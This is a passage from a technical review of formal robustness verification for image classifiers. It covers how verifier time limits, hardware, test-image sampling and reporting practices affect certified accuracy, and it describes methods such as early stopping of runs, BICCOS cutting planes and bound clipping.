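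These estimates of GPU time per additional certified image are rough because they rest on so few images. If the first 100 images are treated as a random sample, two new proofs are compatible with a true gain of 0.2 to 7 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Raising the limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds on CNN-B-Adv therefore takes between about 1.4 and 42 hours per additional image. For the step from 10 to 30 seconds, the range is 35 to 200 seconds. Both ranges are wide, but they are so far apart that sampling error does not explain the steep increase.

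At the mean times for CNN-B-Adv, a full test set of 10,000 images would take 12 hours with a 10-second limit, 24 hours with a 30-second limit and 1,036 hours (43 days) with a 2,000-second limit. Liao and colleagues conclude that about 30 seconds is the best compromise for α,β-CROWN on these networks. This figure depends on their machine and settings, and a slower graphics card would need a longer limit to get as far on each image.

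### Verifiers that gain more from extra time

Liao and colleagues tested MN-BaB on three networks, and a longer time limit helped it much more on one of them than on the other two. The table shows the images left undecided.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 30 s | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s | MN-BaB, 30 s | MN-BaB, 2,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5×100 | 55% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Digits 6×500 | 51% | 50% | 58% | 55% |
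| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 22% | 20% | 43% | 24% |

On CNN-B-Adv, MN-BaB certified 19 images within 30 seconds and 38 within 2,000 seconds. Each extra image took about 49 minutes of computing, compared with five hours for α,β-CROWN. Liao and colleagues suggest that 30 seconds was too short for MN-BaB on a network of this size. MN-BaB's bounds are tighter but take longer to compute, so it may still have been working on easy images when time ran out.

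The time limit also changes how the two verifiers compare. On CNN-B-Adv, α,β-CROWN's lead fell from 21 percentage points at 30 seconds to four at 2,000 seconds. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) compares MN-BaB at 600 seconds with other verifiers at 200, and notes that the longer limit may raise MN-BaB's certified accuracy.

Other kinds of verifier also gained little from very long limits. nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, certified 46% of the images on 5×100 with a limit of 2,000 seconds and 49% with 10,000 seconds. The longer limit added about 37 hours of running time for each of the three extra images certified. A full MILP encoding certified 40% with a limit of 10,000 seconds, the same share that α,β-CROWN certified with 2,000.

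### From 1,000 seconds to 100 on certified networks

The six hard networks in these tests were not trained for certification. In their 2026 comparison of training methods, Kaulen and colleagues studied the effect of the time limit on networks trained for certification, to see whether a shorter limit would change which ones performed best.

Each method's final selection of networks forms a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, between ordinary and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues redrew these curves as they would look with shorter time limits.

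On CIFAR-10, a limit of 100 seconds gave nearly the same curves as 1,000 seconds, while TinyImageNet required 250 seconds. This may be because TinyImageNet has larger images and 199 rival classes, and because α,β-CROWN could process only 16 subproblems at a time on the TinyImageNet networks, compared with 1,024 on the standard CIFAR-10 network.

| Setting and training method | Hours at 1,000 s | Shorter limit | Hours at shorter limit | Reduction |
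|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP | 1,311 | 100 s | 208 | 6.3-fold |
| CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR | 1,585 | 100 s | 227 | 7.0-fold |
| TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP | 208 | 250 s | 119 | 1.7-fold |
| TinyImageNet, SABR | 888 | 250 s | 445 | 2.0-fold |

Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving on CIFAR-10 as more than tenfold, but the hours they report give reductions of six- to sevenfold. Changing only the limit cannot produce a saving of more than tenfold, because an image that times out takes one tenth of the time under the shorter limit, and an image decided within 100 seconds takes just as long as before. The total can fall by a factor of ten only if every image times out. On TinyImageNet, where the limit fell by a factor of four, the saving was only about twofold because the verifier spent a larger share of its time on images it decided within 250 seconds.

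The certified accuracy of individual networks did change. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the curves shift towards higher certified accuracy as the time limit increases, but mostly keep their shape. They plot the accuracies without listing them, but the published hours can be used to calculate an upper bound on the change. At a limit of 100 seconds, the ten MTL-IBP networks took 208 hours, or about 748,000 seconds. Each undecided image took 100 seconds, so at most 7,480 of the 100,000 images were undecided. Average certified accuracy can therefore have risen by at most 7.5 percentage points when the limit went from 100 to 1,000 seconds. The same calculation gives at most 7.4 points for SABR.

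The true increase was probably well below that ceiling. Extending the limit added 1,104 hours for the MTL-IBP networks. Each image can add at most 900 seconds, so at least 4,400 images were still undecided at 100 seconds. Many of them must have run for most of the remaining time. The added hours do not show how many of these images the verifier eventually proved robust.

A longer limit can raise every network's certified accuracy without changing the ranking, for example if each network gains two points. The ranking is less reliable when some networks are much harder to verify than others. Kaulen and colleagues, who tested other network designs with a 300-second limit, warn that a short limit may favor smaller models and that wide networks could do better with more time. In Kaulen's later survey, the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had more than twice as many timeouts as the standard one,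 so it could gain more from a longer limit.

Kaulen and colleagues also preselected the candidates with an incomplete verifier, which favors networks that are easy to verify. A shorter time limit might lower certified accuracy more for networks chosen another way.

The researchers advise using a short limit to find the best networks and a long one for the final published results. For the ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, the first step takes 208 hours. Rerunning three of them at 1,000 seconds, which takes 131 hours each on average, would bring the total to about 600 hours, compared with 1,311 for running all ten at that limit. The researchers also recommend shortening the time limit before cutting back the search for good training settings. Half of that search gave a good approximation in most cases, but some important improvements appeared only in its last quarter.

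### Why each extra second achieves less

According to Liao and colleagues, the gains are small because the number of subproblems a verifier needs to process can double with each further level of splitting, while the number it can process grows only in proportion to the time limit.

If the verifier proves nothing until it has split every subproblem d times, it has to process about 2^(d+1) subproblems in total. The table shows how long this takes at 1,760 subproblems per second, the speed β-CROWN reached on a small CIFAR-10 network in the tests described earlier.

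| Levels of splitting | Subproblems | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 66,000 | 37 seconds |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 20 minutes |
| 25 | 67 million | 11 hours |
| 30 | 2.1 billion | 14 days |
| 40 | 2.2 trillion | 40 years |

The verifier completes 14 levels within a 30-second limit and 20 within a 2,000-second limit. An image that needs 25 levels would take hours and one that needs 40 would take decades, so both time out under either limit.

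Doubling cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, and the images were spread evenly over the levels they need, each doubling of the limit would settle about the same number of images. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 seconds, which is 1.6 doublings, produced 19 more proofs. At that rate, raising it from 30 to 2,000 seconds, which is 6.1 doublings, would produce about 73 more, but α,β-CROWN produced ten.

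One reason for the difference is that splits improve the bound less as the search goes deeper into the tree, as De Palma and colleagues observed in 2021. The verifier usually splits the most useful neurons first, which leaves many that each contribute only a little error. An image whose bound is still far below zero after 15 levels may therefore need hundreds more splits on some branches.

In tests by Liao and colleagues, α,β-CROWN had 10,000 seconds to verify one digit on the 6×500 network and could prove the image robust only up to a radius of 0.0467. Liao and colleagues' own verifier, which passes hard images to a MILP solver, proved the same image robust at a radius of 0.1, more than twice as large. The smallest radius with a known counterexample was about 0.11.

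MILP solvers also make slower progress the longer they run. In another test, Liao and colleagues stopped a full MILP solver at different times and measured the average width of the ranges it had computed for one layer of a digit classifier. The width was 3.35 after 21 seconds, 3.11 after 107 and 2.74 after 606, so running the solver 29 times as long made the ranges only 18% narrower.

### When the number of subproblems does not double

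The doubling is a worst case. On many images, the verifier proves some subproblems at every level and discards them. If it proves a share p of the subproblems at each level, the number left changes by a factor of 2(1 − p). With p at 45%, the number grows by only 10% per level, and a 67-fold increase in the time limit lets the verifier search about 44 more levels, compared with six when p is zero and the number doubles. Once p is above one half, the number of open subproblems shrinks at each level and the search soon ends, so a moderate extension of the limit can turn a timeout into a proof.

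Liao and colleagues measured both kinds of growth on a single image. They ran a MILP solver on the 5×100 digit classifier, encoding a chosen number of neurons exactly and approximating the rest. The solver took 16 seconds with three exact neurons and 17 with nine. Between 21 and 29 exact neurons, the time rose from 48 seconds to 373, roughly doubling with every three neurons added. With all 116 unstable neurons encoded exactly, the solver took 3,300 seconds. If the time had kept doubling at the same rate, the solver would have taken billions of times longer than it did with 29.

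When an image has a counterexample, the verifier does not have to close every branch. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes that branch and bound stops as soon as it finds a real counterexample in any subproblem. The running time then depends on which branches the verifier visits first, rather than on how many levels a proof would need. The verifier may find a counterexample after a few splits or after a million.

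A verifier can also change its method during the search. The 2021 verifier by De Palma and colleagues keeps a running average of how much each split improves the bound. It compares this average with the estimated improvement from using more steps to compute each bound, adjusted for the longer running time. When the estimate for the slower, tighter bounds is higher, it switches to them. It then processes fewer subproblems per second but is more likely to prove each one. Similarly, when α,β-CROWN starts with a MILP solver that is allotted a percentage of the time limit, a longer limit produces tighter ranges for the rest of the search.

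An evaluator therefore cannot always use one long run to work out the effect of a different limit. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) plots the share of properties solved against the time allowed, using runs of up to two hours per property on one processor core. Such a curve, like the competition's cactus plots, is exact for shorter limits only if the verifier does not adapt to its limit.

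### Should evaluators use longer limits?

Kaulen and colleagues argue that research on certified training should aim for networks that take little computation to verify, instead of certifying a few more images with ever longer limits. They are concerned that only groups with large computing clusters can run current evaluations. Their experiment with shorter limits supports their argument, since a 100-second limit is usually enough to tell which training method is better. In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, Kaulen adds that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

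At the larger CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, networks that are quick to verify lose little certified accuracy. Verifying networks trained with the four methods in the comparison took an average of 9 to 16 seconds per image, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The highest certified accuracy was 35.35% for IBP, the simplest method, and 35.74% for MTL-IBP.

At 2/255, the loss is much greater. The IBP network with the highest certified accuracy classified 69.18% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 79.10% for the corresponding MTL-IBP network. A researcher who chose IBP because its networks take less compute to verify would lose about ten points of accuracy on unaltered images and almost nine points of certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues call for new training methods that avoid this loss, but their results do not show whether such methods are possible.

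Liao and colleagues had made the opposing case a year earlier. They point out that many networks cannot be retrained, for example because whoever verifies them has no access to the training data, or because special training does not fit into how they are produced. They also mention properties that cover all possible inputs instead of a small region around one image. Almost every neuron is then unstable, so these properties can be hard to verify however the network was trained. The ResNet in their tests, with an accuracy of 29%, is an extreme example of how much accuracy can be lost in making a network easy to verify.

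This is an argument against relying on training alone, not for longer time limits. Liao and colleagues say that giving branch and bound more time is inefficient on hard networks, and they propose a different algorithm. On CNN-B-Adv, their verifier left 11% of the images undecided with a mean time of 417 seconds, while α,β-CROWN left 20% undecided with a mean of 373 seconds. Both groups therefore consider long runs of an unchanged verifier a poor use of computing time, but they disagree about whether researchers should change the networks or the verifiers.

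A long limit is easier to justify for someone certifying one finished network, who needs only one long run, than for a researcher comparing training methods, who needs one for every candidate. Even for a single network, it makes sense to start with a short limit and extend it in steps, checking after each step how much computing time each new proof took. On the 8×100 digit classifier, a 30-second limit would have saved 32 hours of computing on 100 images and given the same certified accuracy.

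## Can certified accuracies from different papers be compared?

Certified accuracies from different papers are directly comparable only if the evaluators used the same verifier, time limit and test images on similar hardware, and they seldom did. The table lists the protocols of several studies discussed so far and a new one, *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), which concerns attacks that change a few pixels by any amount.

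| Study | Verifier | Time limit | Test images per network | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tjeng and colleagues | MILP | 1,200 s | 10,000 | 8 CPU cores |
| Ferrari and colleagues | MN-BaB | 360 to 2,000 s | 1,000 | RTX 2080 Ti, 16 CPU cores |
| Zhang and colleagues | GCP-CROWN | 200 s | 200 | RTX 3090, 16 CPU cores |
| *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* | BICCOS | 200 s | 200 | H100, 24 CPU cores |
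| Liao and colleagues | α,β-CROWN | 10, 30 and 2,000 s | 100 | Two RTX 4090s, 32 CPU cores |
| Kaulen and colleagues | α,β-CROWN | 1,000 s (300 s for MNIST and some network designs) | 10,000 | H100, 14 or 24 CPU cores |
| Deng and colleagues | FocusBranch | 1,800 s (3,600 s for one network) | 100 or 10 | Four H100s, 48 CPU cores |

BICCOS extends α,β-CROWN by deriving additional constraints during the search. Its scores were probably measured on 200 images, since they move in steps of half a percentage point and the upper bounds match those that Wang and colleagues measured on 200 images.

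Papers can also define the perturbation radius differently. For Deng and colleagues, a radius of 3 allows changes to three whole pixels, or nine brightness values in a colour image. The attack they used on greyscale images counts individual values instead, so they could not use it on their CIFAR-10 network.

### Different verifiers, limits and machines

Kaulen and colleagues list their own networks' results beside those from the papers that introduced each method and from CTBENCH, the comparison by Mao and colleagues. Each cell below gives the accuracy on unaltered images, then the certified accuracy.

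| Setting and method | Original paper | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR | 79.24%, 62.84% | 77.86%, 63.61% | 80.15%, 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP | 80.11%, 63.24% | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR | 52.38%, 35.13% | 52.71%, 35.34% | 54.93%, 34.96% |
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP | 53.35%, 35.44% | 54.28%, 35.41% | 54.18%, 35.27% |
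| TinyImageNet at 1/255, SABR | 28.85%, 20.46% | 30.58%, 20.96% | 40.61%, 28.86% |
| TinyImageNet at 1/255, MTL-IBP | 37.56%, 26.09% | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

Earlier work used the verifiers OVAL or MN-BaB, while Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN. The gains in the last column may therefore come partly from the verifier and partly from better training settings.

The choice of verifier can change certified accuracy by far more than the gains in this table. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, an incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of the images and a complete one certified 63.24%. At 8/255, they certified 34.64% and 35.44%. Two complete verifiers usually differ much less, but even a one-point difference would be as large as most of the CIFAR-10 gains.

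Different time limits sometimes put the newer result at a disadvantage. On MNIST, Kaulen and colleagues stopped after 300 seconds, while the MTL-IBP paper and CTBENCH allowed 1,000. The best IBP network listed by Kaulen and colleagues still reached a certified accuracy of 94.00%, compared with 93.80% in CTBENCH. The shorter limit can only have lowered the 94.00% figure, so it does not explain the small gain.

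Part of the BICCOS evaluation compares the verifier with results copied from other papers. BICCOS had 200 seconds per instance. The MN-BaB results came from a paper with a 600-second limit, and the ERAN results from one that did not document its limit. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS certified 49.0% of the images, MN-BaB 42.5% and ERAN 41.5%. MN-BaB had three times as long as BICCOS, so the time limits do not explain its lower result, although a slower GPU might explain some of the difference. Readers cannot tell from these figures whether ERAN had more time than BICCOS.

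The BICCOS developers avoided another mismatch by rerunning β-CROWN on their own machine. The next table compares their results with those Wang and colleagues published for the same networks in 2021.

| Network | β-CROWN in 2021 | β-CROWN in the BICCOS tests |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 46.5% | 47.5% |

Newer hardware, software and settings raised an existing method's certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. If BICCOS's developers had copied that method's 2021 figures, readers would have credited this increase to BICCOS.

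Two papers with the same time limit "per instance" can also allow very different amounts of time per image, because an instance covers one rival class in oval20 and all nine in oval21. If an evaluator allows 1,000 seconds per rival class, a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 2.5 hours and a TinyImageNet image up to 55 hours.

### Average times that leave out the timeouts

Some papers average the running time over only the images that the verifier proved robust. A verifier that proves more hard images robust then looks slower, because its average includes the time spent on them, while a weaker verifier's average leaves out the images on which it timed out.

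On CNN-B-Adv, the published average times per image are 6.4 seconds for β-CROWN and 17.8 seconds for BICCOS. The β-CROWN average cannot include timeouts, because β-CROWN left 17.5% of the images undecided, and at 200 seconds each these alone would add 35 seconds to the average over all images. The table below includes the timeouts, assuming that every undecided image ran to the limit and the others took no time. The last two rows come from Deng and colleagues, who compared FocusBranch with an earlier verifier, CoVerD+top-t-GP, on a digit classifier with up to six changed pixels.

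| Network | Verifier | Proved robust | Mean over proved images | Mean with timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B-Adv | β-CROWN | 47.5% of all images | 6.4 s | 38 s |
| CNN-B-Adv | BICCOS | 54.5% of all images | 17.8 s | 31 s |
| Digit classifier | CoVerD+top-t-GP | 19 of 61 | 33.1 s | 1,250 s |
| Digit classifier | FocusBranch | 49 of 61 | 53.5 s | 397 s |

In both pairs, the verifier that looked slower turns out to be faster.

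The BICCOS comparison probably mixes averages that include timeouts with averages that exclude them. On four CIFAR-10 networks, MN-BaB's timeouts at 600 seconds would add 21, 45, 51 and 108 seconds to its mean. The published means follow the same pattern, at 38, 68, 71 and 140 seconds, so they appear to include the timeouts. On CNN-A-Adv, the published means are 68 seconds for MN-BaB and 4 for BICCOS, but about 45 of MN-BaB's 68 seconds would come from images that reached its longer time limit.

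### Percentages that leave out the timeouts

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* leaves undecided cases out of its robustness percentages for circuits. A circuit is the part of a network that researchers think produces a particular behaviour, and it counts as robust if its output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every allowed change to the input.

Few cases timed out in the main results, but the rate was higher in some additional tests. For TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft, the researchers tested 100 circuits at each of five tolerances. At the strictest, they report that 32.1% of the circuits found by sampling were robust, with a standard error of 5.2 points. These two numbers fit 26 robust circuits out of 81 decided ones, which leaves 19 timeouts. The same reconstruction gives 12, 5, 5 and 2 timeouts at the other four tolerances. The average timeout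 rate over all five is 8.6%, exactly the rate given in the paper.

If the researchers had counted timeouts as failures, which is how certified accuracy is calculated, the figure would have been 26% instead of 32.1%. The true share could be anywhere from 26% to 45%. At the tolerance used in the main results, the published 9.5% is 9 out of 95, and the true share is between 9% and 14%.

Deng and colleagues count timeouts in the denominator of their verified rate, but leave out images that the network misclassifies or for which an attack has succeeded. On one network that classifies pictures of clothing, FocusBranch verified all 66 remaining images against changes to three pixels, a verified rate of 100%. The test sample had 100 images, so the certified accuracy was 66%. The paper gives both counts, so readers can convert one figure into the other.

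Deng and colleagues also compared FocusBranch with results from a longer run. They could not run CoVerD+top-t-GP on their own machine for the CIFAR-10 network, so they used its published results and counted every proof that took more than 1,800 seconds as a timeout. With that limit, CoVerD+top-t-GP completed proofs for three of five candidate images, and FocusBranch for four. Deng and colleagues did not compare average times because the machines differed.

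Cutting a long run in this way does not correct for differences in machine speed, and here the two verifiers' results differ by a single image.

### How much the choice of images matters

If p is the certified accuracy on n randomly chosen images, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of such samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. With 200 images and a certified accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points and the margin is 6.9 points either way. The last column below shows how large a gap between two separate samples must be before chance is unlikely to explain it.

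| Test images | Margin for one result | Gap needed between two separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 13.9 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 1.4 points |

The first 200 images of a test set behave like a random sample if the set is in random order, though they are not strictly one. An evaluator who runs all 10,000 images has no sampling error for that test set, so the last row matters only for conclusions about other images of the same kind.

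In their original papers, MTL-IBP led SABR by 0.40 points at 2/255 and by 0.31 points at 8/255. A sample of 200 images could not detect differences this small. BICCOS led GCP-CROWN by 0.5 to 5.5 points on seven networks, which is also less than the margin of error for a single sample of 200. GCP-CROWN was the stronger of BICCOS's two closest rivals on most of those networks.

However, BICCOS and GCP-CROWN ran on the same images, which makes the comparison much more precise. Only the images that one verifier proves and the other doesn't are evidence of which is better. On CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS proved 109 images and GCP-CROWN proved 98. If BICCOS proved every image that GCP-CROWN did and 11 more, a lead this one-sided would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 times. If BICCOS alone proved 20 images and GCP-CROWN alone proved 9, the totals would still differ by 11, but chance would produce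 a lead at least that large in either direction about 6% of the time. The published totals are not enough to tell which case is true. On CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, the lead is one image.

The BICCOS developers give no error bars because, they say, verification results are deterministic. Repeated runs on the same images do give the same results, except possibly for images whose proofs finish close to the time limit. But the results also depend on which images are chosen, and this is the larger source of uncertainty for anyone who wants to know how the verifiers would compare on other images.

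### Tuning on the test set

Developers can also raise a training method's certified accuracy by trying many settings and keeping those that score best on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice clearly problematic but followed it to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. They tried 300 settings, CTBENCH tried up to 250, and most earlier researchers tuned by hand.

To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a separate validation set taken from the training images. The resulting trade-off curves were worse for every method at 2/255 and worse almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance on new images. If the networks had fewer images left to train on, that might explain part of the drop.

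Trying more settings also raises the best certified accuracy by chance. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and retraining changes the certified accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the largest that Kaulen and colleagues measured. The best of the ten results will then be, on average, about 0.8 points higher than the mean accuracy that retraining with the same setting would give.

For the same reason, the researchers' 0.5-point threshold for a significant difference is lenient. If two methods are equally good and the certified accuracy of each varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, single networks trained with them will differ by more than 0.5 points almost half the time. The variation is probably smaller in most settings, but a half-point gain based on one network per method is still weak evidence that a method is better.

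### When a claimed gain survives

One verifier can be called better than another on a given set of images if both ran on the same networks and machine with the same time limit. The claim can also be sound if the conditions favoured the verifier that did worse, as MN-BaB's longer limit did. It applies only to limits near the one tested, because a longer limit can change which verifier does better.

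Claims about training methods are harder to check because the networks differ. Testing both networks with the same verifier, time limit and images shows which has more images certified under those conditions, but not necessarily which is more robust. For example, the intervals for the standard and wide networks at 2/255 overlapped, so either network could be the more robust one.

One network is certainly more robust than another on a test set if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's upper bound on robust accuracy. This comparison works across different verifiers, time limits and machines, because a proof or counterexample is valid however long it took to find. Both results must cover the same images and allow the same changes to them.

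Every paper that reports accuracy on unaltered images provides an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a misclassified image cannot count as robust. On TinyImageNet, the original SABR network classified 28.85% of the unaltered images correctly. The MTL-IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 30.67%, so it is more robust than the original SABR network, however many robust images the older verifier failed to certify. Their new SABR network has a certified accuracy of 28.86%, which exceeds the original network's upper bound by one image.

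An attack gives a tighter upper bound on certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with the settings from earlier papers and attacked them. At 2/255, the retrained IBP network withstood the attack on 57.50% of the images. The original MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 63.24%, so its lead over this IBP network does not depend on the verifier or the time limit. The retrained SABR network withstood the attack on 64.06%, so its certified accuracy could be higher or lower than MTL-IBP's.

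At 8/255, the four retrained networks withstood the attack on 35.68% to 38.77% of the images. These percentages are upper bounds on the networks' robust accuracy, and the highest certified accuracy in the original papers for these methods, 35.44%, is below all four. None of those certified accuracies is therefore high enough to show that one method's network is more robust than another's.

Before crediting such a gap in certified accuracy to the training method, researchers also need to train several networks with each method, unless the gap is much larger than the variation between training runs.

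To let readers check a claimed gain, a paper should name the verifier, its version and settings, the hardware, and the time limit, including whether the limit covers a whole image or one rival class. It should also identify the test images and report how many were misclassified, proved robust, shown to have counterexamples, or left undecided, so that readers can calculate both ends of the interval. If it gives an average running time, it should say whether the average includes timeouts.

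A file with the outcome and running time for each image would be even more useful. Readers could use it to count the images on which two verifiers disagree, or to calculate what a long run would have certified under a shorter time limit, as Deng and colleagues did. If the researchers also publish the trained networks, others can run the same verifier on both old and new networks.

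## What cuts the running time without losing certified images?

Undecided images take most of the time in a test-set run, so a verifier can save time by giving up on them sooner or by deciding more of them. To give up sooner, researchers have tried predicting timeouts. To decide more images, they have tried tighter bounds, better splits and settings, and small MILP problems.

### Stopping hopeless runs early

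In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues developed a method that monitors a verifier with a limit of 600 seconds per instance and stops it when a timeout looks almost certain.

1. The verifier runs for ten seconds and pauses at a checkpoint.
2. The method records a set of features that describe the instance and the state of the search.
3. A classifier trained for that checkpoint estimates the probability that the instance will time out.
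4. If the probability is above a threshold θ, normally 0.99, the run ends and the instance counts as undecided. Otherwise the verifier continues to the next checkpoint, ten seconds later.

Some features stay the same throughout the run, such as the gap between the two highest class scores on the unaltered image, the first bounds on the margin, the smallest margin that the attack reached, and the number of unstable neurons. Others change as the search proceeds, including the current lower bound, the number of subproblems, the share of them already proved, the depth of the search tree, and the time the GPU took for its last batch.

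Each classifier is a random forest of 200 decision trees that vote on the prediction. It learns from instances on which the verifier has already reached a decision or the full time limit. A wrong prediction can lose an image that the verifier would have certified, but it cannot produce a false proof.

The table adds up the published results for α,β-CROWN on the eleven benchmarks described earlier. "Solved" again covers both proofs and counterexamples.

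| Threshold θ | GPU-hours | Share of the full running time | Solved instances lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 326 | 100% | 0 of 5,785 |
| 0.99 | 71 | 22% | 17 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 15% | 41 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 11% | 160 |

Kaulen and colleagues report that running time fell by an average of 64%, with equal weight given to 27 combinations of verifier and benchmark, including some with VeriNet and Oval. Total running time for α,β-CROWN fell by more, 78%, because the benchmarks with the most timeouts also took the most time.

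How much time early stopping saves depends on how many instances time out. On the Marabou benchmark, where most instances timed out, it cut the time from 51.7 GPU-hours to 2.5 and lost one solved instance. On the small convolutional digit classifier, it saved about a quarter of an hour and lost ten solved instances. Only one of the 980 instances there had timed out, so the early-stopping classifiers had almost no timeouts to learn from.

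Simply lowering the limit also saves time, but it loses more instances. With a ten-second limit, Marabou would take at most 1.4 GPU-hours but lose at least 11 solved instances instead of one.

These savings leave out the cost of the training runs. Kaulen and colleagues recorded every instance at full length and then simulated early stopping on the recordings. They trained on four fifths of each benchmark, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every instance had been in the test group once. Fitting a classifier took less than a quarter of a second, so nearly all the cost lies in the full-length runs that supply its data. If an evaluator runs a share f of the images without early stopping, and early stopping reduces the time for the rest to a share r, the total is

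f + (1 − f) × r

of the original time. With r at 22%, an evaluator who ran four fifths of the images in full would save only 16%. On a test set of 10,000 images, running 1,000 in full would bring the saving to 70%, provided that 1,000 images are enough to train on.

Kaulen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each verifier and benchmark, so their results do not show whether a classifier trained on one network works on another. If it does not, an evaluator comparing training methods would need to train a new classifier for each network, and there may be dozens.

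### Turning a proof into a constraint

BICCOS turns a proved subproblem, which branch and bound would normally discard, into a cutting plane that can tighten the bounds of other subproblems. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* expresses this constraint in the binary variables of the MILP encoding, where s = 1 means that a neuron is on and s = 0 that it is off.

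Suppose the verifier has proved the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, so the verifier can add the constraint

s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1

to all the other subproblems. The constraint rules out relaxed solutions in which both values are, for example, 0.3. In general, if a proved subproblem has p neurons fixed on and some others fixed off, the constraint is

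(sum of s over the neurons fixed on) − (sum of s over the neurons fixed off) ≤ p − 1.

This constraint has no effect at first within the same search tree, because every remaining subproblem has either neuron 1 on, or neuron 1 off and neuron 3 on, and so already satisfies it. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the constraint by dropping some of the splits that contributed least to the proof and recomputing the bound. If the bound is still positive, the remaining splits give a stronger constraint, and BICCOS tries to drop more.

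The earlier one-pixel example shows why shortening helps. Its margin was 1.25 − a + 2b, with a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 1). Suppose the verifier splits at b first, then splits the branch x ≥ 1 at a. The subproblem with b on and a off is impossible, which gives the constraint s_b − s_a ≤ 0. In the other branch, where b is off, the constraint reduces to s_a ≥ 0, which is always true.

However, the margin is at least 1.25 whenever a is off, whether b is on or off. BICCOS can therefore drop b from the constraint, leaving s_a ≥ 1, which means a must be on. In the branch x < 1, the output of a is then exactly x, and the bound on the margin rises from −0.25 to 0.25, which proves the branch without another split.

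BICCOS also looks for short constraints directly. It first grows several shallow search trees with different splits, since a constraint found in one tree is valid in all of them. After a short time it keeps only the tree it has expanded most often, and works on the subproblems with the fewest splits first. This avoids GCP-CROWN's reliance on a MILP solver, which may not find any cutting planes in time on a large network.

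On the digit classifier CNN-A-Adv, with a 200-second limit, β-CROWN certified 71.0% of the images and BICCOS certified 75.5%. At most 76.5% could be robust, so the undecided share fell from 5.5% to 1%. The published mean times are 3.5 seconds for β-CROWN and 13.4 for BICCOS, but they appear to leave out the timeouts. Including timeouts brings the means to about 13.5 and 12 seconds, so BICCOS certified more images in roughly the same total time.

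### Tightening ranges after each split

α,β-CROWN usually keeps the neuron ranges it computed before the first split. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, found a fast way to update them. Bound propagation has already produced linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the pixels. If the verifier splits a neuron and takes the case where it is on, the neuron's upper bound must be at least zero, and this is a linear constraint on the pixels. The verifier can use such constraints to remove, or clip, parts of the input region that do not belong to the subproblem.

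For example, suppose two pixels can change by x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Neither change can then be negative, so relaxed clipping narrows both ranges to between 0 and 1 and recalculates the neurons' ranges from these. For a neuron with input x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, the range shrinks from between −2.5 and 1.5 to between −0.5 and 1.5, which leaves the neuron unstable. Complete clipping applies the constraint to the neuron directly and gets a range from 0.5 to 1.5, so the neuron is always on and the verifier doesn't have to split it.

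Complete clipping takes more computation. For one constraint, it finds the best value of a single Lagrange multiplier exactly by sorting a list of candidate values. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when Zhou and colleagues stopped it after ten steps. If a network has too many unstable neurons, the verifier applies complete clipping only to the neurons likely to improve the bound most.

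The next table shows the share of images or instances that each combination proved in tests by Zhou and colleagues. The last two rows use instances from VNN-COMP 2024, so they are not certified accuracies.

| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
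| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0% | 49.0% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5% | 70.0% | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

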